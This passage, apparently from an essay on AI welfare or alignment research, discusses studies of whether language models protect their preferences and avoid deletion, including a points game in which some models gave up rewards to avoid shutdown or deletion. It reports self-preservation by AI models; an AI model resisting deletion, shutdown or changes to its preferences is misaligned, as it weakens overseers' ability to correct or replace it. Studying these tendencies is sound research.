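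The copies that identified with their preferences seem to have protected those preferences because they believed they would not survive losing them. That belief is about what the model is rather than what its preferences lead to, so it is not quite an instrumental reason. It is more like the reason of the man who keeps quiet because that is part of being tolerant. If a little training in self-description can change what a model protects, we should be careful about inferring a fixed terminal value from its refusal.

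*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) comes closer to taking the payoff away. Eight models played a game in which they could pick 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point to avoid even mild deletion but ignored shutdown. Most models' choices were less clear. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, only five showed coherent trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

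A model could avoid deletion only to score more points in later rounds. The researchers therefore repeated the game after telling the models that it was the final round. If later points were the only reason to avoid deletion, the models should then have picked 3. Mikaelson and colleagues report that the results were paradoxical and didn't fit a purely strategic explanation.

That is some evidence against one instrumental motive, but the test removed only the points. A model might also expect to be useful to other people after the game, or it might be repeating how human characters talk about death. As with the chess robot, researchers could next tell the model that a better system with the same goals will replace it, and see whether it still gives up points to avoid deletion.
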